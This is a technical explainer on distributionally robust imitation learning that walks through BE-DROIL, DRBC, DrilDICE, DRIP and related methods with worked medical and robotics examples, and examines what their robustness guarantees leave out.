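$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|$$

Suppose after a certain vasopressor dose, blood pressure rose in 70 per cent of the recorded patients, stayed the same in 20 per cent and fell in 10 per cent. In a second hospital, the figures are 60, 25 and 15 per cent. The distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the differences, 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05, which is 0.10. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no outcome in common.

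Total variation belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences, which average some function $f$ of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x q(x)\,f(u_x),\qquad u_x=p(x)/q(x)$$

The function $f$ is convex and equals zero when the ratio is 1. Choosing $f(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$ gives total variation, $f(u)=u\ln u$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(u)=\tfrac12(u-1)^2$ gives a version of the chi-square divergence. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) builds uncertainty sets from all three. Their scales differ, so the two hospitals are 0.10 apart in total variation but about 0.024 apart in Kullback–Leibler divergence and 0.026 in this version of chi-square.

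In the method of Agrawal and colleagues, called BE-DROIL, the uncertainty set contains all dynamics $T$ that stay within a radius $\rho'$ of the nominal dynamics $T^o$ for every state and action:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(T_{s,a},\,T^o_{s,a}\big)\le\rho'\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

With a radius of 0.10, the response to the dose among the second hospital's patients is just inside the set. The limit applies to each state and action separately, so the set also includes odd combinations, such as a robot arm whose joints stiffen only when it turns left.

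### The robust objective

The robust objective is to choose the policy whose imitation loss is smallest under the worst dynamics in the set:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}(\rho')}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_T^{\pi_D}}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_D(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

This is the behaviour-cloning objective with a maximum over $T$ added. Researchers describe it as a game against an imaginary adversary. The learner proposes a policy, and the adversary picks the dynamics that would take the expert into the states where that policy copies the expert worst.

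The expert's rule $\pi_D$ stays the same whatever the adversary does. For example, if patients respond less to a drug, a doctor sees more patients with low blood pressure but treats each of them as before. The objective averages over the states that the expert would reach, not those that the policy would reach through its own mistakes, so it doesn't directly address compounding error.

The record contains no data from the other dynamics, so this maximum cannot be computed from it directly. BE-DROIL works around this in three steps.

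### From unknown dynamics to recorded transitions

The first step replaces dynamics with occupancies. BE-DROIL counts how often the expert makes each transition, meaning a state, an action and the next state together. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, if the dynamics stay within the radius, this occupancy can't move far either:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(d_T^{\pi_D},\,d_{T^o}^{\pi_D}\big)\le\frac{\rho'}{1-\gamma}$$

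The changed dynamics can redirect the present transition by at most $\rho'$. They may also have diverted the expert at earlier steps, which adds at most $\gamma\rho'/(1-\gamma)$. Together these terms bound the occupancy distance by $\rho=\rho'/(1-\gamma)$. The adversary can now choose any occupancy within this larger radius. That set includes every occupancy the original adversary could have produced, and some others, so the new worst case is at least as bad as the old one. The bound is loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value in the BE-DROIL experiments, a radius of 0.01 in the dynamics allows an occupancy distance of 1, so the bound does not exclude any occupancy.

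The second step excludes occupancies that no dynamics could produce. The expert can be in a state only by starting there or arriving from somewhere else, so departures must match starts plus arrivals. The balance equation expresses this as

$$\sum_{s'}d(s,a,s')=\pi_D(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a}d(\tilde s,\tilde a,s)\Big]$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. Counting whole transitions is what makes this usable. An equation in states and actions alone would contain the unknown $T$, whereas here the next state is already part of the occupancy.

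The third step turns the adversary's problem into its dual, an equivalent problem in which each constraint has a price. The price $\tau$ applies to moving away from the recorded occupancy, and a price $Q(s,a)$ applies to breaking the balance equation at each state and action. $Q$ tends to be higher where more imitation loss lies ahead. For each recorded transition, the method calculates

$$e=\mathcal{L}(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_D}\big[Q(s',a')\big]-Q(s,a)$$

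This is positive when the transition brings more loss, now and later, than the price at its starting point had allowed for. The adversary's best choice is then to multiply the transition's share of the record by a weight:

$$w=\max\left(0,\;(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{e}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

This formula uses only the recorded data and the Lagrange multipliers. Training alternates between updating the multipliers and updating the policy. The policy update minimises the ordinary imitation loss, with each transition weighted by $w$.

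The weight requires a function $f$ whose slope changes smoothly, but total variation has a corner at a ratio of 1. BE-DROIL therefore uses soft total variation, $f(u)=\tfrac12\ln\cosh(u-1)$, which rounds off the corner. Soft total variation is never larger than total variation, so the bound from the first step still holds.

### A handover with three states

The chi-square divergence makes the arithmetic easier because its weight is $\max(0,\,1+e/\tau)$. It lacks the link to the first step's bound, so it serves here only to show the mechanism. Suppose every handover begins in an approach state. In the recordings, the arm is on course one step later in 80 per cent of handovers and off course in the other 20 per cent, and it then stays that way. The expert has one action in each state. With $\gamma=0.5$, the first step accounts for half of the total occupancy.

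The policy's imitation loss is 0.1 in the approach and on course, 0.6 off course, and 0.15 on average over the record. If the adversary has a chi-square radius of 0.125, the solution is $\tau=0.2$, with $Q=0.3$ in the approach and on course, and $Q=0.8$ off course.

| Transition | Share of record | Loss in first state | $e$ | Weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach → on course | 0.40 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
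| Approach → off course | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.20 |
| On course → on course | 0.40 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Off course → off course | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.20 |

The second row shows the effect of looking ahead. The policy copies the approach well, but this transition takes the arm off course, so $e=0.1+0.5\times0.8-0.3=0.2$ and its weight is $1+0.2/0.2=2$. The new shares describe a possible world in which the arm goes off course 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, and the average loss is 0.2. Training now gives twice as much weight to the off-course state. If that reduces the loss there to 0.1, the adversary can no longer raise the average loss by changing how often each state is visited.

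Reweighting helps only when the policy can't match the expert in every state, because weights have no effect on losses that are already zero. For this reason, *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* tests its reweighting method on policies too simple to fit every state. Reweighting also can't add transitions that are missing from the recorded data.

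A high loss may also come from erratic demonstrations rather than a poor policy. If human operators had acted unpredictably whenever the arm went off course, no policy could predict their actions well there, and the weights would double the influence of that data.

### Visits that could never happen

BE-DROIL builds on DRBC, an earlier method from *Distributionally Robust Behavioral Cloning for Robust Imitation Learning* (2023). That paper introduced the problem of using state-action pairs recorded under a single set of dynamics to learn a policy that withstands changed dynamics. Like BE-DROIL, DRBC trains against the worst distribution within a total variation radius, but it has no balance equation. Agrawal and colleagues object that many of the distributions its adversary can choose do not correspond to any possible dynamics.

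In the handover example, an adversary with the same chi-square radius but no balance equation would raise the off-course share of occupancy to 25 per cent and cut the approach's share to about 42 per cent, giving an average loss of 0.225. This case is impossible because every handover begins with an approach, and the first step always carries half of the occupancy. Training against it would leave the policy less prepared for conditions that can occur.

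*Mitigating Covariate Shift* presents a related method, DrilDICE, for a different problem. BE-DROIL's adversary changes the dynamics but not the expert's behaviour. DrilDICE keeps the dynamics fixed, and its adversary looks for the worst set of visits that is close to the data and that some policy could produce under those dynamics. This suits skewed records, such as those from a sensor that keeps breaking down in summer.

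Its simplest test is a grid of four rooms that an agent must cross to reach a goal. One room made up 8.9 per cent of the expert's data, and the researchers raised its share to 40 per cent. A cloned policy then chose correctly in 26 of that room's 27 states but did worse elsewhere. In the worst quarter of its runs, it scored 55 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100. DRBC scored 56 and DrilDICE scored 80.

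The researchers also skewed the recordings of three simulated robots. DrilDICE had the best average score in 17 of 18 settings where they changed the mix of states or actions, and in 11 of 12 where they sampled some parts of each run more than others. DRBC beat plain cloning in only 9 of the 18 and 5 of the 12, which suggests that the balance equation matters for this kind of shift. However, DRBC is meant for changed dynamics, which these settings did not test.

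Reweighting could not make up for very poor coverage. When most of the data for one running robot came from late in each run, every method scored below 6. The paper also reports only a weak correlation between a policy's imitation error and its score on the task, which matters for all these methods because they limit imitation error without directly controlling task performance.

### Tests on altered robots

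Agrawal and colleagues tested BE-DROIL on four standard simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. The experts were trained programs. After training on data from the normal robots, each policy had to control altered ones, with 100 runs per setting. The researchers changed gravity, joint damping and thigh stiffness on Hopper; gravity, foot damping and motor range on Walker2d; hip stiffness, ankle stiffness and motor range on Ant; and back stiffness, damping and friction on HalfCheetah.

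Plain cloning failed quickly, with Hopper falling over after moderate changes and Walker2d's legs falling out of step. DRBC did better, but its scores fell steadily. BE-DROIL's scores stayed high the longest on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and its Ant score hardly changed even with weak motors and stiff joints. On HalfCheetah, BE-DROIL did best when the back stiffened, but its score fell more steeply than DRBC's as damping and friction increased.

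The two methods were not tuned or trained in the same way. DRBC had a radius and learning rate tuned for each robot, while BE-DROIL used one configuration, chosen on Ant. The results on Hopper and Walker2d are therefore stronger evidence for BE-DROIL than the result on Ant. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the HalfCheetah result to the fixed configuration and report that preliminary re-tuning of the learning rate and radius largely closed the gap. The methods also differed in network details, batch size and length of training, so the balance equation may not explain all of BE-DROIL's gain.

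The algorithm also only approximates the theory. A record contains few starting states (six for Walker2d), so BE-DROIL treats every recorded state as a possible start. In the handover example, runs would no longer have to begin with an approach, and the balance equation would exclude much less.

### Starting from a pretrained model

BE-DROIL has to train a new policy for every task. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) applies the same idea to a behaviour foundation model. Such a model trains in advance on recordings of a robot exploring without a task, and learns where many policies would take the robot. A short list of numbers, $z$, selects one of these policies. To imitate a new expert, the standard method keeps the model fixed and searches for the $z$ whose policy best matches a few demonstrations.

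The robust versions change only this search. The "Heavy" version finds the $z$ with the smallest worst-case loss, using BE-DROIL's balance equation and weights. The "Light" version drops the balance equation, and its adversary moves a fixed share of visits from the states with the lowest loss to the state with the highest. This is quicker to calculate but more pessimistic.

The researchers tested twelve movements, such as walking, running and jumping, on three simulated robots. They combined these with different physical changes and pretraining data to make 60 test tasks. Each method received four demonstrations per task. In most settings, Heavy did best, Light came second and the standard search declined fastest, and the gap widened as the changes grew.

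Both robust versions also beat DRBC and BE-DROIL on a walking robot with added body mass, and they needed far less time per task:

| Method | Time per task |
|---|---|
| DRBC | 5 h 23 min |
| BE-DROIL | 6 h 10 min |
| Standard search | 1 min |
| Robust search, Light | 5 min |
| Robust search, Heavy | 10 min |

These times exclude pretraining, which developers do once for all tasks. Pretraining also needs a lot of exploratory data. In one test, the methods were indistinguishable after pretraining on 100,000 transitions and differed clearly only with a million. A robot can collect such data by exploring freely in a simulator, but a hospital has no comparable record of random treatment.

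The comparison probably overstates the new methods' advantage over the older ones. A pretrained behaviour foundation model also generated the expert demonstrations, so the search was for a kind of behaviour that such models can already produce, while DRBC and BE-DROIL had to learn it from four demonstrations. Even so, under the larger changes BE-DROIL caught up with the standard search or slightly outperformed it, which is evidence that training for the worst case is itself useful.

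### Correcting disturbances as they happen

Control engineers take another route. Instead of preparing the policy for every disturbance, they add a second controller that cancels disturbances while the machine is running. Gahlawat and colleagues call their version DRIP. They consider three paths from the same demonstrations: the expert's path $x^\star$ in a model of the machine, the learned policy's path $\hat x$ in that model, and the real machine's path $X$. The distance between the real machine and the expert can't exceed the sum of two gaps:

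$$\|X-x^\star\|\;\le\;\underbrace{\|\hat x-x^\star\|}_{\text{copying error}}+\underbrace{\|X-\hat x\|}_{\text{disturbances and model error}}$$

A separate layer limits each gap. The imitation layer uses Taylor series imitation learning, which trains the policy to match both the expert's actions and how those actions would change if the state changed slightly. The policy therefore learns how to respond to a small drift, even if the demonstrations contain none.

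Gahlawat and colleagues turn this into a bound by assuming that the expert's control is contracting, which means nearby paths converge at a known rate $\lambda$. Their result implies that the copying gap never exceeds $\Delta_g/\lambda$ times the largest error in the policy's actions, where $\Delta_g$ is an upper limit on how strongly actions move the machine. For example, if $\Delta_g=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, action errors of at most 0.01 keep the policy within 0.02 of the expert's path, however long it runs.

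The second layer is an adaptive controller. It repeatedly predicts the machine's next state, compares the prediction with the measured state, attributes the difference to a disturbance and adds a smoothed correction to the policy's action. It needs no training data. Its certificate limits how far the distribution of the real machine's states can be from the distribution of the model's states, if engineers know in advance how large the unknown forces can be.

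The certificate uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. This suits physical machines because a small shift in position gives a small distance. If a robot's hand is always a millimetre to the left of its recorded position, the Wasserstein distance is one millimetre, while the total variation distance is 1, the maximum.

Staying near the expert is not enough if the expert works close to a danger. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, add two things to the training of the imitation layer. The policy must match the expert under the worst distribution within a Wasserstein radius of the expert's path, and it pays a penalty if its next state comes too close to a forbidden region. For a straight boundary, the required margin is

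$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\delta/n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the radius, $\delta$ the accepted risk and $n$ the number of boundaries. With two boundaries, a 10 per cent risk and a radius of 0.02, the margin is about 0.09.

The method was tested on a simulated drone that learned from ten demonstrations to fly a circle of radius 0.8. Two boundaries, also at 0.8, just touched the circle, so the expert's path left no room for error. The ordinary learned policy followed the circle in calm conditions but strayed under disturbances. Adding the adaptive controller brought the drone back towards the circle, but it entered the forbidden region in all three cases. Only the version with both the adaptive controller and the new training avoided that region, by leaving the expert's path near the boundaries.

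This shows that a safe policy sometimes has to imitate less closely. The evidence comes from one simulated task, which the certificate does not fully cover. The researchers chose the radius by trial because its true value depends on the policy they were trying to learn, and they used a penalty that discourages violations without forbidding them.

The approach also requires more than demonstrations. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan assume access to the slopes of the expert's policy, meaning how its actions change with small changes in the state. These are easy to obtain when the expert is a program, but a doctor's recorded doses do not show how the doctor would have responded to a slightly different patient. The adaptive controller needs a good model, frequent measurements and actions that take effect quickly. The drone's controller updated every hundredth of a second, whereas a fluid order given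 every four hours affects a patient slowly, and its effect is hard to separate from the course of the illness.

### Learning after deployment

A policy can also keep learning once it is in use. In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) describe RAIL, a method that starts offline and adapts online. Its offline stage adds recordings from novices or half-trained programs to the expert's demonstrations. As in density-ratio weighted cloning, a classifier gives more weight to more expert-like actions.

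The offline stage alone made a large difference when the researchers added random noise to the state readings of the same four robots. Without noise, RAIL and plain cloning scored about the same. At the highest noise level, RAIL scored 62 on Hopper and 49 on Walker2d, compared with 10 and 1 for cloning. RAIL's advantage came from being trained on many more states. In further tests, even recordings of random behaviour helped more than near-expert recordings that covered a narrower range of states. These scores can't be compared with BE-DROIL's, because noise in the readings is different from a change in dynamics.

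Once deployed, RAIL estimates how likely each state would have been in its training data. If the estimate stays below a threshold for more than 20 steps, RAIL collects the policy's recent states and actions, updates the classifier and retrains the policy, giving more weight to actions that look expert-like. States very far from the training data have less influence on the classifier, to keep the update cautious.

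Yoon and Seo found that updating the policy after a lasting shift in conditions improved scores on the noisy robots. Updating at every step worked less well overall, and waiting for a lasting shift cut training time by about 54 per cent. A policy that treated all its own actions as correct got steadily worse, because it learned from its mistakes as if they were an expert's actions.

RAIL avoids that problem only to the extent that its classifier is correct. No expert labels the new states, so the classifier scores them by their resemblance to old demonstrations, but the right action under new conditions may not resemble anything the expert did before. Mistakes during these updates do no harm when a simulated robot falls over, but in a hospital the updates would be an experiment on patients. The updated policy would also no longer be the one that developers had tested.

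## What does the robustness guarantee leave out?

A robustness guarantee for imitation limits the gap between the policy's actions and the expert's. If a policy's worst-case loss over BE-DROIL's uncertainty set is $\varepsilon$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_T^{\pi_D}}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_D(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } T\in\mathcal{T}(\rho')$$

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the chosen set. Their definitions also imply several other limits, which they do not discuss.

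### Harm is not in the formula

A policy that copies the expert exactly has zero loss in every state, so its worst-case loss is zero however large the uncertainty set is. It is therefore an optimal solution to the robust problem, even if it harms patients. If doctors gave one group too little pain relief, a policy that does the same would score better than one that treats everyone properly.

Changed conditions can make this more serious because the formula keeps the expert's rule fixed. Suppose patients at a new hospital respond half as strongly to a vasopressor. Doctors there would eventually notice and adjust their practice, but a policy that kept to the old doctors' rule would still satisfy the guarantee. The old rule might partly compensate, since it would give more of the drug to a patient whose blood pressure stays low, but the formula doesn't require it to compensate enough.

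Robust reinforcement learning optimises reward instead. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) looks for the policy with the highest total reward under the worst dynamics in the set. If the reward penalises deaths or collisions, the guarantee covers them. Imitation learning has no reward, so designers have to account for harm separately, as Aboudonia and Hovakimyan did by specifying regions that their drone must avoid.

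BE-DROIL's published test scores also measure the total reward that the simulated robots earned, and the guarantee does not limit total reward.

### The policy's own drift

The guarantee does not limit compounding error, because the robust objective averages over the expert's states. Suppose a robust policy disagrees with the expert at most 1 per cent of the time in states the expert visits, under every dynamics in the set. Ross and Bagnell's bound applies to each of those dynamics separately, but it does not rule out failure at every step of a 100-step handover.

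Robust training may still reduce drift as a side effect. Disturbances push an expert off the usual path more often, so training for them gives more weight to recorded states away from that path. This may help a drifting policy that ends up in some of the same states, but only if the recorded data includes them.

### Situations missing from the record

BE-DROIL's weights cannot add transitions that are missing from the record. Agrawal and colleagues note in a proof that the weights on such transitions "do not affect the objective".

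The uncertainty set they start from is wider than this. Suppose a screwdriver never slipped in the gripper during the demonstrations, but slips 5 per cent of the time once the gripper wears down. The total variation distance between the old and new dynamics is 0.05, so a set with that radius includes the change. But the weighted objective doesn't account for it, so the policy could do anything with a slipped screwdriver without raising its training loss.

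The discrepancy arises in the step from distances to weights, which assumes that the new dynamics produce only transitions that were possible under the old dynamics. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, point out that earlier theoretical work on total variation sets made the same assumption by defining the distance as an f-divergence. They prove a version of the worst-case formula without this assumption, but it contains the lowest value of any state, including states the learner has never seen.

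The equivalent for imitation would be the highest loss in any state, which nobody can calculate without knowing what the expert would do in every state. The "Light" method for behaviour foundation models uses the highest loss among states that the expert visited. A more cautious designer could assume the maximum possible loss in all other states. If the loss ranges from 0 to 1 and up to 5 per cent of visits could be to states the expert did not visit, this adds at most 0.05 to the bound. The bound would then cover those states, but training could not reduce the part they add.

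A neural network usually acts similarly in similar states, so training on recorded states also affects the policy in similar states that were not recorded. This effect may explain much of what robust training achieves, but the proof does not cover it.

### The curse of support shift

Lu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can overcome some gaps in experience. They call this problem the curse of support shift, where the support is the set of states that can occur.

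The example has a good state, which earns one point per step, and a bad state, which earns nothing. Each run starts in the good state and lasts three steps. In the training environment, the good state always leads back to itself, so the bad state never occurs in training. After deployment, the worst dynamics in the set move the learner to the bad state with probability $\rho$. One of the two actions there is more likely to lead back to the good state, but training provides no information about which one.

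Suppose $\rho=0.1$, and the two actions lead back to the good state with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 under the training dynamics. Choosing the wrong action lowers the average score per run by $0.1\times(0.9-0.2)=0.07$ points. More training runs do not help, because they all stay in the good state. Making the bad state possible but extremely rare in training hardly helps either. If the chance of reaching it halves with each extra step in the task, the number of runs needed to learn about it grows exponentially with the number of steps.

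The theorem applies to learners that collect their own data by acting in the training environment. Lu and colleagues stress that a fixed dataset with good coverage of the bad state avoids the problem, so the theorem does not rule out robust offline imitation. But a fixed dataset that omits the bad state gives the learner no information about it either, and expert demonstrations often omit it.

Lu and colleagues also identify an assumption that removes the problem, namely that the worst state has zero value under every policy. An example is a robot that has fallen and cannot get up. The worst dynamics then send the robot straight to that state, where the learner does not need to know how to act.

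In intensive care, death would satisfy the assumption. With a radius of 0.10, a tenth of the surviving patients would then die at every step under the worst-case dynamics, so at most $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent, would survive 20 steps under any policy. The assumption makes the mathematics manageable by leaving out the recoverable emergencies in which a doctor's choice matters most.

### How small the covered changes are

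With $\gamma=0.99$, BE-DROIL's bound multiplies a change in the dynamics by 100, so a change of 1 per cent at each step reaches the maximum occupancy distance. A typical occupancy radius of 0.8 corresponds to a change of only 0.008 at each step. The radii for DRBC on the four robots ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, which at the same discount correspond to changes of about 0.002 to 0.006. The two hospitals in the earlier vasopressor example differed by 0.10, so a radius large enough to guarantee coverage of that difference would exclude nothing.

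Part of the problem is that the bound is loose. It adds up the changes at every step, although a run that the new dynamics have already diverted cannot be diverted a second time. Allowing for this gives a tighter limit:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(d_T^{\pi_D},d_{T^o}^{\pi_D}\big)\le\frac{\rho'}{1-\gamma+\gamma\rho'}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a change of 1 per cent now moves at most about half of the occupancy, but a change of 10 per cent can still move 92 per cent of it. Even with $\gamma=0.95$, which suits a treatment of about 20 steps, a 10 per cent change can move 69 per cent. A better bound would therefore make small radii more meaningful, but it would help little with differences as large as those between the two hospitals.

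Soft total variation, the smooth distance that BE-DROIL uses in practice, has a lower maximum. Its function satisfies $f(u)\le f(0)+u/2$, and the average of $u$ over the record is 1, so the distance can never exceed

$$f(0)+\tfrac12=\tfrac12\ln\cosh(1)+\tfrac12\approx0.72$$

An occupancy radius above 0.72 rules nothing out, so only the balance equation and the contents of the record limit the adversary.

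Agrawal and colleagues list the radius they used for DRBC on each robot, but their published settings for BE-DROIL don't include one, so readers can't calculate which changes BE-DROIL's guarantee was meant to cover.

### Altered gravity falls outside the set

The changes in BE-DROIL's tests were outside any useful total variation set. Its simulator is deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. If gravity rises from 9.81 to 9.82 metres per second squared, a falling leg is moving about 0.0001 metres per second faster after a hundredth of a second. All the probability has then moved to a different state, so the total variation distance is 1. A set needs a radius of 1 to include the altered robot, but a set that large includes every possible dynamics.

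The theorem therefore does not explain why BE-DROIL's robots kept walking when gravity or joint stiffness changed. Those results come from tests, so they support the method only for changes like the ones tested. The robots may have kept walking because the new weights made the policy copy the expert more accurately in difficult states, which would help under many kinds of change.

The tests also covered a limited range of faults. In their work on behaviour foundation models, Agrawal and colleagues weakened the motors of a simulated running robot by up to 30 per cent. They stopped there because the robot could barely move at 40 per cent in exploratory tests. They also avoided restricting its joints to less than 60 per cent of their normal range, where no method could produce a normal gait. When they limited the motor commands of a four-legged robot, every method's performance collapsed beyond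 a certain point. These limits make sense for comparing methods, since a policy cannot be judged on a robot that cannot walk at all. But a worn motor in a factory may weaken by more than 30 per cent, and the guarantee does not specify where performance starts to collapse.

### Measuring how far outcomes move

The Wasserstein distance, which DRIP's certificate uses, handles small physical changes better. In the gravity example, all the probability moves, but only by 0.0001 metres per second, so the Wasserstein distance is tiny. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of moving a policy to a second robot arm with slightly different dynamics.

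This approach requires a sensible way to measure distance between states. For a patient, the designer has to decide how many units of lactate count as much as one unit of blood pressure. The distance can also hide dangerous cases because it averages changes across patients. If every patient's blood pressure is 1 mmHg lower than in the record, the Wasserstein distance is 1 mmHg. It is also 1 mmHg if 2 per cent of patients have a pressure 50 mmHg lower and the rest are unchanged. A set with a radius of 1 mmHg includes both changes, although the first is harmless and the second could kill people.

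Using a Wasserstein set does not guarantee the benefit. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses one in which any two different states are a distance of 1 apart. The Wasserstein distance then equals total variation, so the altered robot is again at the maximum distance.

A Wasserstein guarantee also depends on the loss changing gradually between nearby states. If the loss rises by at most $K$ per unit of distance, any shift in the distribution of states within a Wasserstein radius of $\rho_W$ around the recorded one raises the average loss by at most $K\rho_W$. For example, if the loss rises by at most 0.2 per centimetre and the radius is half a centimetre, the average loss rises by at most 0.1.

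*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020) uses this kind of reasoning to connect changed dynamics with shifted states. In effect, the adversary moves each recorded next state a little and is penalized for the distance. This creates a difficulty for imitation that reinforcement learning with a known reward does not have, because the shifted state is not in the record and nobody knows what the expert would have done there. The designer has to assume that the expert's actions change gradually as the state changes.

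Many medical rules change abruptly at a threshold. A doctor who starts a vasopressor whenever mean blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg will start it at 64 but not at 66. Adding robustness does not necessarily smooth out such jumps. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) describes a problem in which the Wasserstein worst case is identical to the ordinary case, and there is still no limit on how steeply the value changes between states.

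The table compares how the main distances treat altered gravity in a deterministic simulator and next states that never occurred under the old dynamics.

| Distance | Slightly altered gravity | New next states |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, ordinary definition | At the maximum distance, 1 | Allowed, up to the radius |
| Total variation as an f-divergence | Excluded | Excluded |
| Kullback–Leibler or chi-square | Excluded | Excluded |
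| Wasserstein, with a physical scale | At a small distance | Allowed if they are close enough |

The choice of distance also affects how much data a method needs. In Shi and Chi's main result for Kullback–Leibler sets, the amount of data needed to guarantee a good policy grows in proportion to $1/P_{\min}$, where $P_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest outcome that the best robust policy could encounter. If the rarest reaction to a drug occurs once in 1,000 doses instead of once in 100, the guarantee requires ten times as much data. The data must also cover the states that the best robust policy would reach under the changed dynamics.

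### Worst cases that cannot occur together

BE-DROIL's initial uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that it limits each state and action separately. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that this lets the adversary choose the worst outcome for each state and action independently.

Real changes are often linked across states. Gravity, for example, is the same whether a robot's leg is up or down. Suppose higher friction raises a policy's loss by 0.1 in half of the states and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, while lower friction does the reverse. If the policy visits both halves equally, neither change affects its average loss. An adversary that can choose the friction separately in each state raises the average by 0.1, although friction on a real floor doesn't vary this way.

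Rectangular sets include every linked change within the radius, but they also include impossible combinations of changes, which can make a policy too cautious. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) gives this as a reason for looser forms of rectangularity, such as one that lets the adversary choose separately for each state but links its choices across the actions in that state. Designers accept the drawback because finding the worst case in an arbitrary set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large problems.

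An uncertainty set defined by a few shared quantities, such as gravity and friction, is narrower and closer to how machines change. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies such sets and notes that they are less conservative. To use one, engineers need a model of how each quantity affects the next state. They can realistically build that model for a robot arm, but none exists for most septic patients.

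BE-DROIL's switch to occupancies also gives its adversary more freedom. The occupancy radius limits only the total change across all states, so the adversary can concentrate most of that change on a few states and alter the dynamics there by far more than $\rho'$.

### Choosing the radius

If the radius is too small, the set excludes the change that occurs. If it is too large, the policy is trained for conditions it will never meet and may perform worse in ordinary ones. Agrawal and colleagues measured this trade-off for the "Heavy" version of their method by testing radii of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on a four-legged robot that had to jump while the ground became softer. With smaller radii, the robot did better on normal ground, but its performance fell sharply on soft ground. Larger radii slightly reduced performance on normal ground and made the decline more gradual. They judged 0.8 the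 best compromise and used it in all their experiments.

However, 0.8 probably does not describe the size of a real set. Heavy uses soft total variation, which cannot exceed about 0.72, so radii of 0.8 and 1.0 define the same set. Any difference between their results must come from the training procedure, where the radius also affects how quickly $\tau$ changes. The experiment shows that 0.8 is a useful setting for the algorithm, but not that the robot is safe against changes of a known size.

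*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a second experiment that supports the general trade-off. Policies for the simulated one-legged Hopper were trained with radii from 1 to 50, on a different scale, and then tested with added noise. A small radius was enough at a noise level of 0.05. At 0.2, a radius of 1 gave poor results, but radii of 20 or 50 restored performance.

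Both groups compared radii by testing policies under changed conditions and measuring reward. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) likewise recommends training policies with several kinds of uncertainty set and comparing them in test environments, because choosing a set requires prior knowledge of the dynamics and the shift. A hospital that learns only from its own records has no test environments.

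One alternative is to calculate the radius from the amount of data. Panaganti and colleagues do this separately for each state and action. For total variation, with many states, their radius is

$$\rho_{s,a}=\min\left(1,\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{N(s,a)}}\right)$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times state $s$ and action $a$ appear together in the record. The true dynamics behind the record then lie inside the set with high probability. In a small simulation of an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake, the method found the best policy from about 4,000 samples without tuning. A standard method failed with 100,000 samples because the data covered many actions poorly.

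This radius accounts for uncertainty about the old dynamics, and it shrinks towards zero as the record grows. A large record from one hospital would therefore produce a tiny radius, even though the next hospital may be no more similar to the first. The calculation also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 patient states and 25 doses, a radius of 0.10 requires 100,000 recorded uses of each dose in each state, or 2.5 billion decisions in total.

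Past changes are a better guide to future ones. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius at a high quantile of forecast errors, so that most observed errors fall inside it. A group of hospitals could do something similar by measuring how far patients' responses differed between sites or years, and choosing a radius that covered 95 per cent of those differences. They would need enough patients at each site, because small samples differ by chance even when the underlying dynamics are the same. They would also be assuming that the next change will resemble earlier ones, which might not be true if a new drug or disease appeared.

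Developers could also calculate the worst-case loss at many radii, find the largest radius at which the loss is still acceptable, and ask doctors or engineers whether a larger change is plausible. As with $\Gamma$ for hidden confounding, people must still judge what is plausible, and here they need a distance they can interpret. An engineer may know that a joint's friction varies by 10 per cent, but in a deterministic machine that change translates into a total variation distance of 1.

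### Is a limited guarantee better than none?

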